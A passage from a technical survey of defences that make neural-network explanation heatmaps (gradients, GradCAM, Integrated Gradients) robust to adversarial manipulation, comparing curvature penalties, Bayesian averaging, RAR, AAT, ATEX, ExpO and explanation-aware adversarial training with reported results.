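which takes two backward passes. A single random vector already gave a relative error of only about 6%. The penalty needs a smooth activation function, because the Hessian of a ReLU network is zero almost everywhere.

They trained 145 versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the three settings. Then they added random noise to all 10,000 test images and measured the correlation between the gradient heatmaps before and after. For the results in the table, the noise had a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

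| Network | Test accuracy | Heatmap correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no added measure | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU, moderate weight decay ($\lambda = 0.0005$) | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| ReLU, strong weight decay ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 81.4% | 0.64 |
| Softplus with $\beta = 10$, moderate weight decay | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| Softplus with $\beta = 1$, moderate weight decay | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| Softplus with $\beta = 10$, moderate weight decay, Hessian penalty $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ | 88.2% | 0.73 |
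| The same with $\zeta = 10^{-4}$ | 86.5% | 0.88 |
| The same with $\zeta = 10^{-2}$ | 82.7% | 0.90 |

The Hessian penalty gave by far the largest gain in correlation for the accuracy lost. At $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ it raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.73 and lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point. Raising $\zeta$ from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-2}$ lowered accuracy by almost four points and barely improved the correlation. With $\zeta = 10^{-6}$ and no weight decay, the correlation also reached 0.73, but accuracy was 85.7%, so weight decay mainly improves accuracy in this combination. With all three measures in place, the correlation also rose for other explanation methods, from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer.

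However, the images that the paper calls adversarially perturbed contain random noise, not noise chosen to do the most damage. An attacker looks for the few directions in which the gradient turns fastest, and random noise in thousands of dimensions mostly misses them. The table therefore shows how to make heatmaps steadier under random noise, but not how much harder they become to forge.

### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

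Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) did test against attackers in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. Their method, Smooth Surface Regularization, penalises curvature in the direction where it is strongest, instead of in the average direction. It adds the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures this curvature, to the training loss. A small perturbation of size $\delta$ changes the gradient by at most about $\delta$ times this eigenvalue.

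It also works for ReLU networks, because it uses the Hessian of the training loss and not of the class score. The class scores are piecewise linear, but the loss bends smoothly as the network turns scores into probabilities. This has the approximate form

$$\tilde{H} = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

where $p$ holds the class probabilities and the columns of $W$ are the gradients of the class scores. The largest eigenvalue comes from a matrix with one row per class, so for CIFAR-10 the computer handles a 10 by 10 matrix instead of a 3,072 by 3,072 one.

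The shortcut changes what the penalty acts on. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is $p_1 p_2\lVert w_1 - w_2\rVert^2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two score gradients. Training can reduce it by making the gradients smaller or the predictions more confident, but neither change removes a kink. The method is therefore closer to a penalty on large gradients than its name suggests.

Wang and colleagues attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images on each of several versions of a ResNet-20 classifier. They ran two kinds of prediction-preserving attack for 50 steps at four perturbation limits, then combined the distances between original and attacked heatmaps over the four limits into one score, where 0 means no change. For Simple Gradients, the normally trained network scored 0.70 under one attack and 0.72 under the other. Smooth Surface Regularization lowered these scores to 0.45 and 0.41, and ordinary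 adversarial training lowered them to 0.55 and 0.47. A loss that compares explanations directly lowered them to 0.12 and 0.03, but that network classified only 49.5% of its training images correctly.

The comparison with adversarial training deserves little weight because the training perturbations were tiny. Their total size was 0.25 on a scale where a single colour value runs from 0 to 255, which is less than one step of brightness in one pixel. The researchers noticed that adversarial training protected heatmaps much better when they rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1. Even without the rescaling, it beat their method on some measures.

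Smooth Surface Regularization took 0.18 hours per pass through the training data, compared with 0.24 for adversarial training and 0.44 for the loss on explanations. How much it reduces accuracy is harder to judge, because the paper reports accuracy on the training images. That accuracy was 81% at the chosen strength of 0.3 and 62% at 0.9.

### Averaging over many networks

A Bayesian neural network smooths differently, by averaging the predictions of many networks that all fit the training data. In *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021) averaged LRP heatmaps in the same way.

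They argue that real images fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Training fixes how a network behaves along the sheet, but hardly limits its gradient at right angles to it. Suppose two networks agree on all real images, and their gradients at one image are (1, 5) and (1, −5), where the first number points along the sheet and the second points off it. Averaging the gradients gives (1, 0), which removes the arbitrary part and keeps the informative part. The paper proves that this cancellation is complete for an infinitely wide network with unlimited training data, fully converged training and no prior preference among weights. Even then, the theorem covers only images on the sheet, and an attacker's perturbation usually moves the image off it.

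Carbone and colleagues attacked 500 test images per dataset and counted how many of the most relevant pixels were still among the most relevant afterwards. On handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, Bayesian networks kept clearly more of these pixels than normal or adversarially trained networks. In one example where the attack failed to change the label, the overlap was 0.68 for the Bayesian network and 0.46 for a normal one. On CIFAR-10 the improvement was modest.

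Most of these attacks targeted the prediction, but the researchers also ran three that targeted the heatmap. The Bayesian networks kept their advantage against those three, but each attack ran for only 10 steps. Dombrowski and colleagues had used 1,500 steps to forge LRP heatmaps in 2019, so an attacker who ran more steps might well do better. The defence also takes a lot of computation. The tests used up to 100 sampled networks for each heatmap, and the researchers consider accurate Bayesian training impractical at large scale for now.

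### What the bound leaves uncovered

The Hessian bound applies to the raw gradient, before software drops the signs and merges the colour channels for display. The bound still holds after dropping the signs and taking the largest or the average of the three channels, because neither step can enlarge the change in the explanation. Summing the channels, as Dombrowski and colleagues do, can enlarge it by a factor of at most $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7.

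Rescaling matters much more. A change of 0.1 is invisible in a gradient of length 10, but it can change the whole heatmap if the gradient's length is 0.1, because the display stretches both gradients to the same range. The 2019 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the gradient never falls below a fixed length, while the 2020 bound does not address it. Weight decay is prone to the problem because it shrinks the gradient along with the curvature. For example, one Softplus network in the 2020 experiments had strong weight decay ($\lambda = 0.005$) and an average Hessian norm of 9.5, and another had a Hessian penalty, no weight decay and a norm of 8.5. Their curvature was almost equal, but the heatmap correlation was 0.64 for the first and 0.84 for the second. A defender should therefore look at curvature relative to the gradient's length.

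The bound does not cover GradCAM, because its heatmap depends on activation maps as well as gradients. A guarantee for GradCAM would have to limit how fast both the maps and their weights change with the image. A smooth network probably helps limit both, but none of the experiments above included GradCAM.

The bound applies to the score of a single class, so, like the same-class notions in the previous section, it constrains prediction-preserving attacks but not dual ones. It does not constrain a large visible patch either, because the change it permits grows with the size of the perturbation.

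*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) proves that an attacker who trains the model can freely choose the gradients that point off the sheet of real images without changing the prediction for any real image. The resulting function can be perfectly smooth and still give a misleading heatmap for every image. Carbone and colleagues build their proof on the same fact, but their cancellation requires networks that fit the data in different, unbiased ways. A dishonest supplier could break that requirement by delivering 100 networks that are all biased in the same direction.

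### Do these measures carry over?

Only the Bayesian network is clearly a defence built for predictions that carries over to explanations. Earlier work had shown that Bayesian networks resist gradient-based attacks on predictions, and Carbone and colleagues applied them to explanations without changing the training. Stable predictions alone don't account for the more stable heatmaps. In normal networks, heatmaps shifted a lot even on images whose predicted probabilities hardly moved under attack, whereas in Bayesian networks heatmap stability and prediction stability rose together. The evidence is limited to small images, one family of explanation methods and short attacks.

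Weight decay is a borderline case of a defence carrying over from predictions to explanations. It works unchanged, but it was first meant to improve generalisation, not to defend predictions against attacks, and the evidence that it helps explanations comes from tests with random noise. Softplus with a low $\beta$ was chosen for explanations, although the function itself is older.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested their own curvature penalty, which acts on the class score. They mention a related penalty that others had proposed against ordinary adversarial examples, but their experiments don't show whether it would protect heatmaps without modification. Wang and colleagues argue that a defence built for heatmaps should also help protect predictions, because limiting the largest gradient near each image should steady both. They support this with a derivation, not with attacks on predictions.

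## Penalising unstable attributions during training

Curvature penalties stabilise heatmaps indirectly. A developer can also do this directly by attacking the model's explanations at every training step and penalising how much they change, much as ordinary adversarial training does with predictions. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known version, RAR. Later methods mostly change what the loss compares or which perturbed inputs it uses.

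### The RAR loss and what it bounds

For a training image $x$, the simpler of RAR's two losses is

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{x}} \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde{x})\rVert_1$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The maximum runs over every image $\tilde{x}$ within the perturbation limit, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. IG stands for Integrated Gradients, with two changes from the usual heatmap. The path starts at the clean image instead of a neutral baseline, and the gradients belong to the loss instead of the class score:

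$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,\tilde{x}) = (\tilde{x}_i - x_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \ell(x+\alpha(\tilde{x}-x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Each value measures how much one pixel's change contributes to the change in the loss. The L1 norm sums the absolute values.

The contributions sum to the change in the loss, and a sum is never larger than the same sum without minus signs, so

$$|\ell(\tilde{x})-\ell(x)| = \Big|\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,\tilde{x})\Big| \le \lVert \mathrm{IG}(x,\tilde{x})\rVert_1$$

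A small penalty therefore protects the prediction. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, a loss of about 0.1, and the norm stays below 0.5 for every allowed perturbation. The loss then stays below about 0.6, which keeps the probability above 54%, so the label cannot flip.

The reverse does not hold, because contributions can cancel, and an attacker who wants to preserve the prediction looks for changes that cancel. For example, if changing one pixel adds 3 to the loss and changing another subtracts 3, the loss stays the same but the norm is 6.

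Ordinary adversarial training does not penalise unstable attributions. Chen and colleagues show this by replacing the norm in the RAR loss with a plain sum and setting $\lambda = 1$. The penalty then becomes the largest possible rise in the loss, and the whole expression becomes the loss on the worst perturbed image, $\max \ell(\tilde{x})$, which ordinary adversarial training minimises. With the norm in place and $\lambda = 1$, the RAR loss is never smaller than this worst-case loss, so lowering the RAR loss also limits the damage from prediction-only attacks. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) derives a similar link for a later variant.

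The two losses are the same for a linear classifier. The worst attack moves each pixel in the direction that raises the loss, so all the contributions are positive and none cancel out.

The linear case also shows a weakness in the penalty. A linear classifier has the same Simple Gradients heatmap for every image of a class, so no attack can change the heatmap without changing the label. The RAR penalty is still above zero, and training can reduce it only by making the loss less sensitive to the pixels. The penalty therefore measures how strongly the changed pixels affect the loss, which is related to, but different from, how much the displayed heatmap changes.

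### What RAR achieved

Chen and colleagues tested the loss above, which they call IG-NORM, and a second loss, IG-SUM-NORM, which adds the norm to the loss on the attacked image and so combines RAR with ordinary adversarial training. They ran prediction-preserving attacks and counted how many of the most relevant pixels (the top 100, or the top 1,000 for photographs of flowers) stayed among the most relevant.

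On the flowers, the overlap was 8% for a normally trained network, 56% after ordinary adversarial training, 65% with IG-NORM and 66% with IG-SUM-NORM. Accuracy on clean images was 87%, 84%, 85% and 82% respectively. Ordinary adversarial training supplied most of the gain in overlap. A 2026 head-to-head comparison takes this observation further. The paper's claim that its own models are consistently better holds in full only for IG-SUM-NORM. By rank correlation, which compares the order of all pixels, IG-NORM fell slightly behind ordinary adversarial training on the flowers and on small pictures of clothing.

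The losses were also hard to minimise. On handwritten digits, the penalty was still 10 to 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1. Because the penalty contains gradients, the optimiser has to differentiate them, which the researchers found became very unstable as networks grew deeper.

### Comparing the heatmaps themselves

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, wrote a more general loss that includes RAR and ordinary adversarial training as special cases:

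$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{x}} d\big(h(\tilde{x}), h(x)\big)$$

The developer can choose any smooth distance $d$ and any differentiable explanation method $h$. If the correct explanation of an image is known, it can replace $h(x)$ as the target.

Their own version, AAT, compares standard Integrated Gradients heatmaps, with a black image as the baseline. Its distance is $(1-r)/2$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two heatmaps, so it runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a perfect inversion. AAT trains on worst-case perturbations, but the search for them stops as soon as the label changes. A second version, AdvAAT, adds the loss on the attacked image to the quantity being maximised. The table gives results for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10. Overlap is the share of the most relevant pixels that were still among the most relevant after an attack that preserved the prediction.

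| Training | MNIST: accuracy under attack | MNIST: overlap | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | CIFAR-10: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 12.1% | 0.43 | 89.9% | 0.0% | 0.17 |
| Ordinary adversarial | 92.7% | 0.52 | 80.3% | 43.9% | 0.66 |
| AAT | 0.0% | 0.76 | 73.7% | 0.4% | 0.86 |
| AdvAAT | 77.1% | 0.77 | 72.2% | 24.9% | 0.90 |

AAT made the heatmaps much more stable but did not protect the predictions from attack. This does not contradict the RAR inequality, because correlation ignores scale and can stay at 1 while a class score falls sharply. AAT also never trains on an image whose label has flipped. Ivankay and colleagues conclude that robust predictions help explanations, but that robust explanations help predictions only to a limited degree.

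Two of their side experiments give reason for caution about small differences between methods. In the first, they trained adversarially robust digit classifiers from different random starting weights. The overlap of Simple Gradients heatmaps was 0.40 with one kind of initialisation and 0.11 with another, although both networks classified about 99% of clean digits correctly. In the second, the attack's strength depended on its settings. The attack replaces the missing second derivatives of ReLU with those of Softplus, but with an extreme value of $\beta$ these also vanish and the attack becomes weak. The main tests used only seven attack steps, with three restarts.

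The overlap measure is too sensitive to small shifts. A heatmap shifted sideways by a pixel or two looks the same to a person, but its list of top pixels may share few entries with the original's. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* finds that even random noise looks like a strong attack under such measures.

Another successor, *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (2019), changes what the gradient is compared with, rather than how the distance is measured. It trains on worst-case perturbations so that the gradient for the true class resembles the image and the gradient for the strongest rival class does not. Since a perturbed photo looks almost like the original, gradients that resemble their images must also resemble each other. In the comparison by Ivankay and colleagues, this method had the best overlap on CIFAR-10, at 0.93, but only 0.52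 on digits. Most pixels in a digit image are black and therefore zero, so they add nothing to the similarity, whatever their gradients are.

### Steady heatmaps that also protect the label

The two-heatmap bound of Boopathy and colleagues suggests that explanation training alone can protect labels if it keeps the heatmaps at their original scale and includes the rival classes. Their penalty sums the absolute changes in the CAM heatmaps for the true class and all other classes. Because the developer cannot know which class an attacker will choose, the penalty weights each rival class in proportion to the probability that the model gives it on the attacked image.

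The method has two versions. Int trains on the perturbation that changes the heatmaps most, and Int2 on the one that most harms label prediction. On CIFAR-10, at the perturbation size used in training, ordinary adversarial training kept 17% of labels correct, Int kept 27% and Int2 kept 29%. Adding the usual adversarial loss to Int2 raised its share to 33.5%. On digits, ordinary adversarial training kept 89% correct at the training size, compared with 84.5% for Int2. When the perturbation was one-third larger, ordinary adversarial training fell to 0%, while Int2 kept 38.5%.

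The CIFAR-10 comparison probably overstates the advantage. Ivankay and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 43.9% of labels correct against perturbations of nearly the same size. The networks and attacks differed, but the gap suggests the 17% comes from a weak baseline. Similarly, IG-NORM kept 81% of digits correct in the RAR paper but 0.5% in the tests by Boopathy and colleagues, who attacked for 200 steps.

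There is better evidence that the protection is real. If a defence merely hides gradients, stronger attacks typically do no better than weak ones, but against Int and Int2, larger perturbations and more attack steps both did more damage. The heatmaps also remained stable. After attacks on the explanation of digits, the rank correlation was 0.91 for Int and 0.92 for Int2, against 0.86 for ordinary adversarial training and −0.09 for a normal network. Int was at least four times faster than the methods based on Integrated Gradients because it uses CAM, which needs no gradients.

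Boopathy and colleagues also examined how hard it is to fool the label and the heatmap at once. Flipping the label while controlling the heatmap takes at least as large a perturbation as flipping the label alone, because any perturbation that does both also flips the label. The two perturbations may be the same size, and earlier researchers had found that keeping a flipped label from showing in the heatmap took little extra effort.

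Boopathy and colleagues reply that those researchers checked only one class. They made a network classify a photograph of a monkey as a fish while changing the heatmaps as little as possible. The attack could keep the monkey heatmap almost intact, but the fish heatmap then changed a lot. When the attack had to preserve both, a large discrepancy remained even at larger perturbation sizes. An operator who looks only at the predicted class would miss this discrepancy. The argument also does not cover attackers who leave the prediction unchanged.

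### Random and structured perturbations

Searching for the worst perturbation multiplies the computation needed for training, and several methods avoid the search. In *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2023) instead draw a random perturbation within the limit. They also address the rescaling problem, which weakens curvature bounds and affects losses based on the plain distance between two gradients.

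Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) for the clean image and (0, 1) for the perturbed one, so that the heatmap has moved entirely from one pixel to the other. The distance between them is 1.41. Dividing the weights of the network's last layer by 100 reduces the distance to 0.014, yet the labels stay the same and the rescaled heatmaps still have nothing in common. Joo and colleagues therefore use the angle between the gradients instead:

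$$\tfrac12\big(1-\cos(\nabla g(x+\delta),\nabla g(x))\big)$$

This is 0.5 in the example, both before and after the division. They also show that for a small perturbation of size $\epsilon$, the penalty is at most about $\epsilon\lVert H\rVert_F/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the class score $g$, which gives a formal basis for comparing curvature with gradient length.

The angle-only version, which the researchers call CRC, also has a drawback. A gradient can keep its direction while shrinking towards zero at the edge of the trained region, and then point the opposite way just beyond it. The final method therefore adds the plain distance back as a second penalty.

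In the paper's experiments, the combined loss made heatmaps more robust than recent alternatives did on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, without a significant loss of accuracy. The paper presents this as the first such test on anything larger than CIFAR-10, although Ivankay and colleagues had already used another subset of ImageNet in 2020. Random perturbations keep the computation manageable at that scale, but they give no control over the rare directions an attacker would search for.

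*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents ATEX, a method that pushes an already trained network towards varying in only one direction around each training image. The gradient of a function that varies in only one direction always lies along that direction, so its heatmap can change only in scale. ATEX first moves the image a short way along its SmoothGrad heatmap and records the original network's output there. It then moves the image in a random direction at right angles to the heatmap and trains the new network to give the recorded output at that point too. The loss contains only outputs, so training avoids second derivatives.

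ATEX was tested on images of digits and small pictures of clothing, against attacks that highlighted a random square of 5 by 5 pixels or suppressed the 50 most relevant pixels. For the suppression attack on clothing, at the largest perturbation size, the rank correlation was 0.69 with ATEX and 0.54 for a Softplus network without it. The gain was smaller for weaker attacks, and in one test on digits the overlap of top pixels was slightly worse with ATEX than without it. Accuracy on clothing fell from 88.4% at the smallest training distance to 87.0% at the largest.

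ATEX lets the output change along the heatmap, which is roughly the direction an ordinary attack on the label takes, so it would be a poor defence for predictions by itself. But ordinary adversarial training helped networks more if they had been trained with ATEX first, at least against a simple one-step attack.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (Plumb, Perer and colleagues, 2019) introduces ExpO, a method designed to improve explanations rather than to resist attacks. For each training point, ExpO draws random neighbours, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for them, and penalises the error of the fit. This makes the network easier to describe with LIME. On a range of tabular data sets, from house prices to hospital deaths, the error of the explanations fell by at least 25% and often by more than half, with little effect on accuracy.

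Plumb and colleagues also asked 60 people to raise a model's predicted house price by changing one feature at a time. After excluding a few who had apparently clicked at random, they found that participants took an average of 8.0 steps with the ExpO model's explanations and 11.5 with the normal model's. This is rare evidence that this kind of training makes explanations more useful to people. They state that ExpO does not address adversarial attacks.

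A second version of ExpO, for images, penalises changes in the network's output among random neighbours. On digits, the average squared distance between neighbouring heatmaps fell from 6.94 to 0.0008. This distance depends on scale, and a network with flatter outputs has smaller gradients, so the drop does not measure how much steadier the rescaled heatmaps became.

| Method | Perturbed inputs in training | What the penalty compares | Second derivatives |
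|---|---|---|---|
| RAR | Worst case | Pixel contributions to the loss | Yes |
| AAT | Worst case with the same label | Heatmaps, by correlation | Yes |
| Int, Int2 | Worst case for the heatmap or for the label | CAM heatmaps for all classes | No |
| CRC with added distance | Random | Direction and length of gradients | Yes |
| ATEX | Structured: along and across the heatmap | Outputs | No |
| ExpO | Random | Outputs and a linear fit (or outputs only) | No |

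### A constant heatmap scores perfectly

A model can get a perfect score on any loss that measures only stability by showing the same heatmap for every image, such as one that always highlights the centre.

The classification loss rules out the crudest form of this solution, a model that ignores its input. Such a model's explanations are steady, but a developer who checks accuracy will notice that its predictions are useless. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested seven approaches, and the best stability score went to a ResNet-50 whose ReLU had been replaced with a smoother function after training. Its heatmaps did not change under attack, but it classified only 10% of images correctly, which is chance level for ten classes.

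A network can also stay accurate and lower the penalty with heatmaps that reveal little about its decisions. In the earlier example, the gradients were (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the network adds 100 times the sum of the two pixels to every class score, its labels and probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between scores. But the gradients become (101, 100) and (100, 101), and the angle penalty falls from 0.5 to about 0.00002. The heatmap is then almost the same for every image and almost unrelated to the decision. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, the same change turns the heatmap into a copy of the photograph, which a faint perturbation hardly alters.

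The angle term in CRC and the correlation in AAT both use raw class scores, so in principle both reward this shortcut. Weight decay would discourage it, and no experiment has shown that training produces it. Still, a good stability score and good accuracy together don't prove that a heatmap is meaningful. RAR avoids the problem because anything added equally to all class scores cancels out in its loss. It also cancels out in the log-probabilities that Mehrpanah and colleagues use to compute their heatmaps. ExpO doesn't reward the shortcut either, because its linear fit absorbs the added term completely and the error stays the same.

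### Transformers and text

Mehrpanah and colleagues drop the penalty and raise the learning rate instead. Large steps keep overshooting regions where the loss bends sharply as the weights change, so training settles in flatter ones. The researchers prove that, under some idealised assumptions, flatness with respect to the weights brings flatness with respect to the input.

They trained each network from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and measured how far an attack could turn the gradient's direction, on a scale from 0 to 2. For ResNet-50, the average fell from 0.61 to 0.10, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. Ordinary adversarial training lowered the average to 0.21. Penalising the size of the gradient lowered it to 0.11 with 84% accuracy, but took about four times as long as normal training. A vision transformer had less room to improve, as its average started at 0.11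 and fell to 0.07 with adjusted learning rates.

The same training can backfire for attention weights, which users of transformers often look at instead of gradients. Softmax attention distributes a total weight of 1 over the parts of the input. An attacker can shift very little of this weight if it is always spread almost evenly, but if a layer can put all of it on one part, the attacker may be able to move it to another and change the map completely. Higher learning rates make such concentration more likely. When the researchers replaced softmax with a form of attention whose weights need not add up to 1, the attention maps became steadier as well, though only with some activation functions. This replacement is impractical for most large models because developers cannot reuse the weights of an existing pretrained transformer.

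Text models have received much less attention. Baniecki and Biecek list one method for protecting the explanations of language models against perturbed inputs. The image methods do not carry over directly, because an attacker who rewrites a sentence swaps whole words and cannot change each one slightly. Ivankay and colleagues make this objection to training that aligns gradients with the input, since such alignment has no obvious meaning for words. Their own framework measures the distance between explanations without using the input, so it could in principle compare word scores, but they tested it only on images.

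## Ordinary adversarial training tested on explanations

Ordinary adversarial training has appeared so far mainly as a baseline. It usually made heatmaps much steadier, although its loss does not include them. Hahnemann and colleagues tested it as a defence in its own right, comparing three ordinary methods, an explanation-aware version of each, and three existing defences for explanations (RAR, ATEX and CRC) against the same attacks on GradCAM. Noppel's thesis reports the same experiments.

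### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training nests one optimisation, the attack on the current model, inside another, the search for better weights $\theta$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_{\text{out}}(\theta, x, x+\delta^*, y)\big], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L_{\text{in}}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. The inner loss $L_{\text{in}}$ defines the simulated attacker's goal, and the outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ defines what the model learns from the attack. Ordinary adversarial training leaves the heatmap out of both losses.

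The inner search usually uses projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, PGD moves every pixel value by a small fixed amount in whichever direction helps the attacker, then trims any change that exceeds $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$.

The three ordinary methods differ in the outer loss. PGD-AT minimises the usual classification loss, cross-entropy (CE), on the attacked image $\tilde{x}$:

$$L_{\text{PGD-AT}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(\tilde{x}), y)$$

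where $f$ gives the class probabilities. TRADES applies the classification loss to the clean image instead, and adds a penalty if the attack changes the probabilities:

$$L_{\text{TRADES}} = \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The developer can raise $\lambda$ for more robustness or lower it for better accuracy on clean images. MART gives this penalty more weight on images that the model finds hard:

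$$L_{\text{MART}} = \mathrm{BCE}(f(\tilde{x}), y) + \lambda\,\big(1 - f_y(x)\big)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\, f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

BCE is a variant of cross-entropy, and $f_y(x)$ is the probability of the correct label. The penalty has a weight of 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 0.6 when it is 0.4.

### The explanation-aware versions

Hahnemann and colleagues changed both losses. The simulated attacker now pursues one of the goals of an explanation-aware attack, and the outer loss gains terms that compare heatmaps. Let $h$ be the heatmap of the model in training, $h_0$ the heatmap of the original model before any defensive training, and $d$ the distance between two heatmaps. The three versions add these terms:

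$$\text{X-PGD-AT:}\quad \lambda_e\, d\big(h(\tilde{x}), h_0(x)\big)$$

$$\text{X-TRADES:}\quad \lambda_1\, d\big(h(x), h_0(x)\big) + \lambda_2\, d\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big)$$

$$\text{X-MART:}\quad \lambda_1\, d\big(h(\tilde{x}), h_0(x)\big) + \lambda_2\, d\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big)\big(1 - d(h(x), h_0(x))\big)$$

All three tie the new heatmaps to the original ones, so a constant heatmap no longer gets a perfect score.

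The last factor in X-MART is modelled on a factor in MART that gives extra weight to images the model gets wrong, but X-MART's version gives extra weight to images whose heatmap is still close to the original. The factor also barely varies. In the experiments, the average distance between original and new heatmaps was between 0.04 and 0.1, which keeps the factor at around 0.9 to 0.96.

X-PGD-AT is the same as AdvAAT, the second method of Ivankay and colleagues, except that it uses GradCAM instead of Integrated Gradients. The version of RAR in this comparison differs more from the original. It replaces the original penalty with the distance between the GradCAM heatmaps of the clean and the attacked image, so its results are weak evidence of how well RAR works as Chen and colleagues designed it.

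### The test

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and ResNet20, a small convolutional network. The researchers trained three original models, each with at least 91.57% accuracy, and then applied every defence to all three. No pixel value could change by more than 8/255 of its range in training or in the final attacks.

The tests used white-box attackers, who know the defended model completely. Each test searched again for the best attack settings against that model, then ran the attack for 500 steps. Flipping a label took few steps, but forging a heatmap took at least 200. The choice of attack also mattered, because an attack that usually fails on undefended models would make any defence look good. When the attack simply made the correct label as unlikely as possible, this goal outweighed the heatmap goal, and only 23% of heatmaps on undefended models came close to the target. When the attack instead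 aimed for the most likely wrong class, 99% did.

The targeted attacks were meant to produce a heatmap that highlights a square. Seven annotators sorted heatmaps into those close to the square and those too far from it, and agreed fairly well. The researchers counted an attack as successful if its heatmap was less than 0.084 from the square, the threshold that best matched the majority's judgements. The fooling rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack succeeded.

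Four further measures are average distances, each a mean squared difference between two heatmaps:

| Measure | Heatmaps it compares | Better for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeability | Attacked heatmap and the attacker's target | High |
| Vulnerability | Clean and attacked heatmap of the defended model | Low |
| Drift (called "fidelity" in the paper) | Clean heatmaps of the original and the defended model | Low |
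| Deviation | Clean heatmap of the original model and attacked heatmap of the defended one | Low |

PGD-AT had a clean accuracy of 76.1%. Under the targeted prediction-preserving attack, its accuracy was 95.9%, with a fooling rate of 0.3%, forgeability of 0.193, vulnerability of 0.014, drift of 0.044 and deviation of 0.040. Accuracy was higher under attack because this attack pushes each prediction towards the correct label, which corrects many of the model's mistakes, so the high figure is not a sign of robustness.

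The square root of each distance gives a rough typical difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Attacked heatmaps remained about 0.44 away from the square, beyond the annotators' limit of 0.29, and differed from their clean versions by only about 0.12. Defensive training had moved the clean heatmaps by about 0.21, so it changed what an operator sees on an ordinary image more than the attack did.

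### Attacks that keep the prediction

The largest differences between defences appeared under prediction-preserving attacks. Each explanation-aware version was trained against the same kind of attack later used to test it. The first three results columns are for the attack that targets the square, and the last is for the untargeted attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Vulnerability, targeted | Vulnerability, untargeted |
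|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9% | 99.8% | 0.163 | 0.329 |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.017 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 0.065 | 0.303 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 0.011 | 0.037 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 0.041 | 0.098 |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 0.079 | 0.294 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 0.067 | 0.098 |
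| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 0.059 | 0.175 |

The three ordinary methods stopped the targeted attack almost completely. It succeeded on between 10 and 30 of the 10,000 test images, which the paper rounds to 0%. The methods also withstood the untargeted attack. The correlation between clean and attacked heatmaps was −0.47 on undefended models and between 0.86 and 0.89 after ordinary adversarial training.

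X-PGD-AT and RAR gave practically no protection against the square, and X-MART gave little. ATEX and CRC prevented more than half of the forgeries, which is better than the paper's word "ineffective" suggests, but an attacker who succeeds on three images in ten can try another image. CRC's fooling rate varied widely between the three models.

X-PGD-AT also shows why vulnerability alone can mislead. Its vulnerability to the targeted attack was less than half that of an undefended model, yet the attack still reached its target, the square, on 99.9% of images. Training had also changed the clean heatmaps, so vulnerability, which measures the distance from the clean heatmap to the forged one, no longer showed how successful the forgery was.

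X-TRADES is an exception to the main result. It matched the ordinary methods against the square and kept 88.1% accuracy on clean images, eight points more than the best of them. It was somewhat weaker against the untargeted attack. Most heatmaps hardly moved but a minority moved a lot, so the spread in vulnerability across images is larger than the averages. Small differences in vulnerability therefore deserve little weight.

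### Attacks that change the prediction

The next table covers attacks that also flip the label. Accuracy here is the share of images the model still labelled correctly under attack.

| Training | Explanation-preserving: accuracy | Explanation-preserving: vulnerability | Dual, targeted: accuracy | Dual, targeted: fooling rate | Dual, untargeted: accuracy | Dual, untargeted: vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
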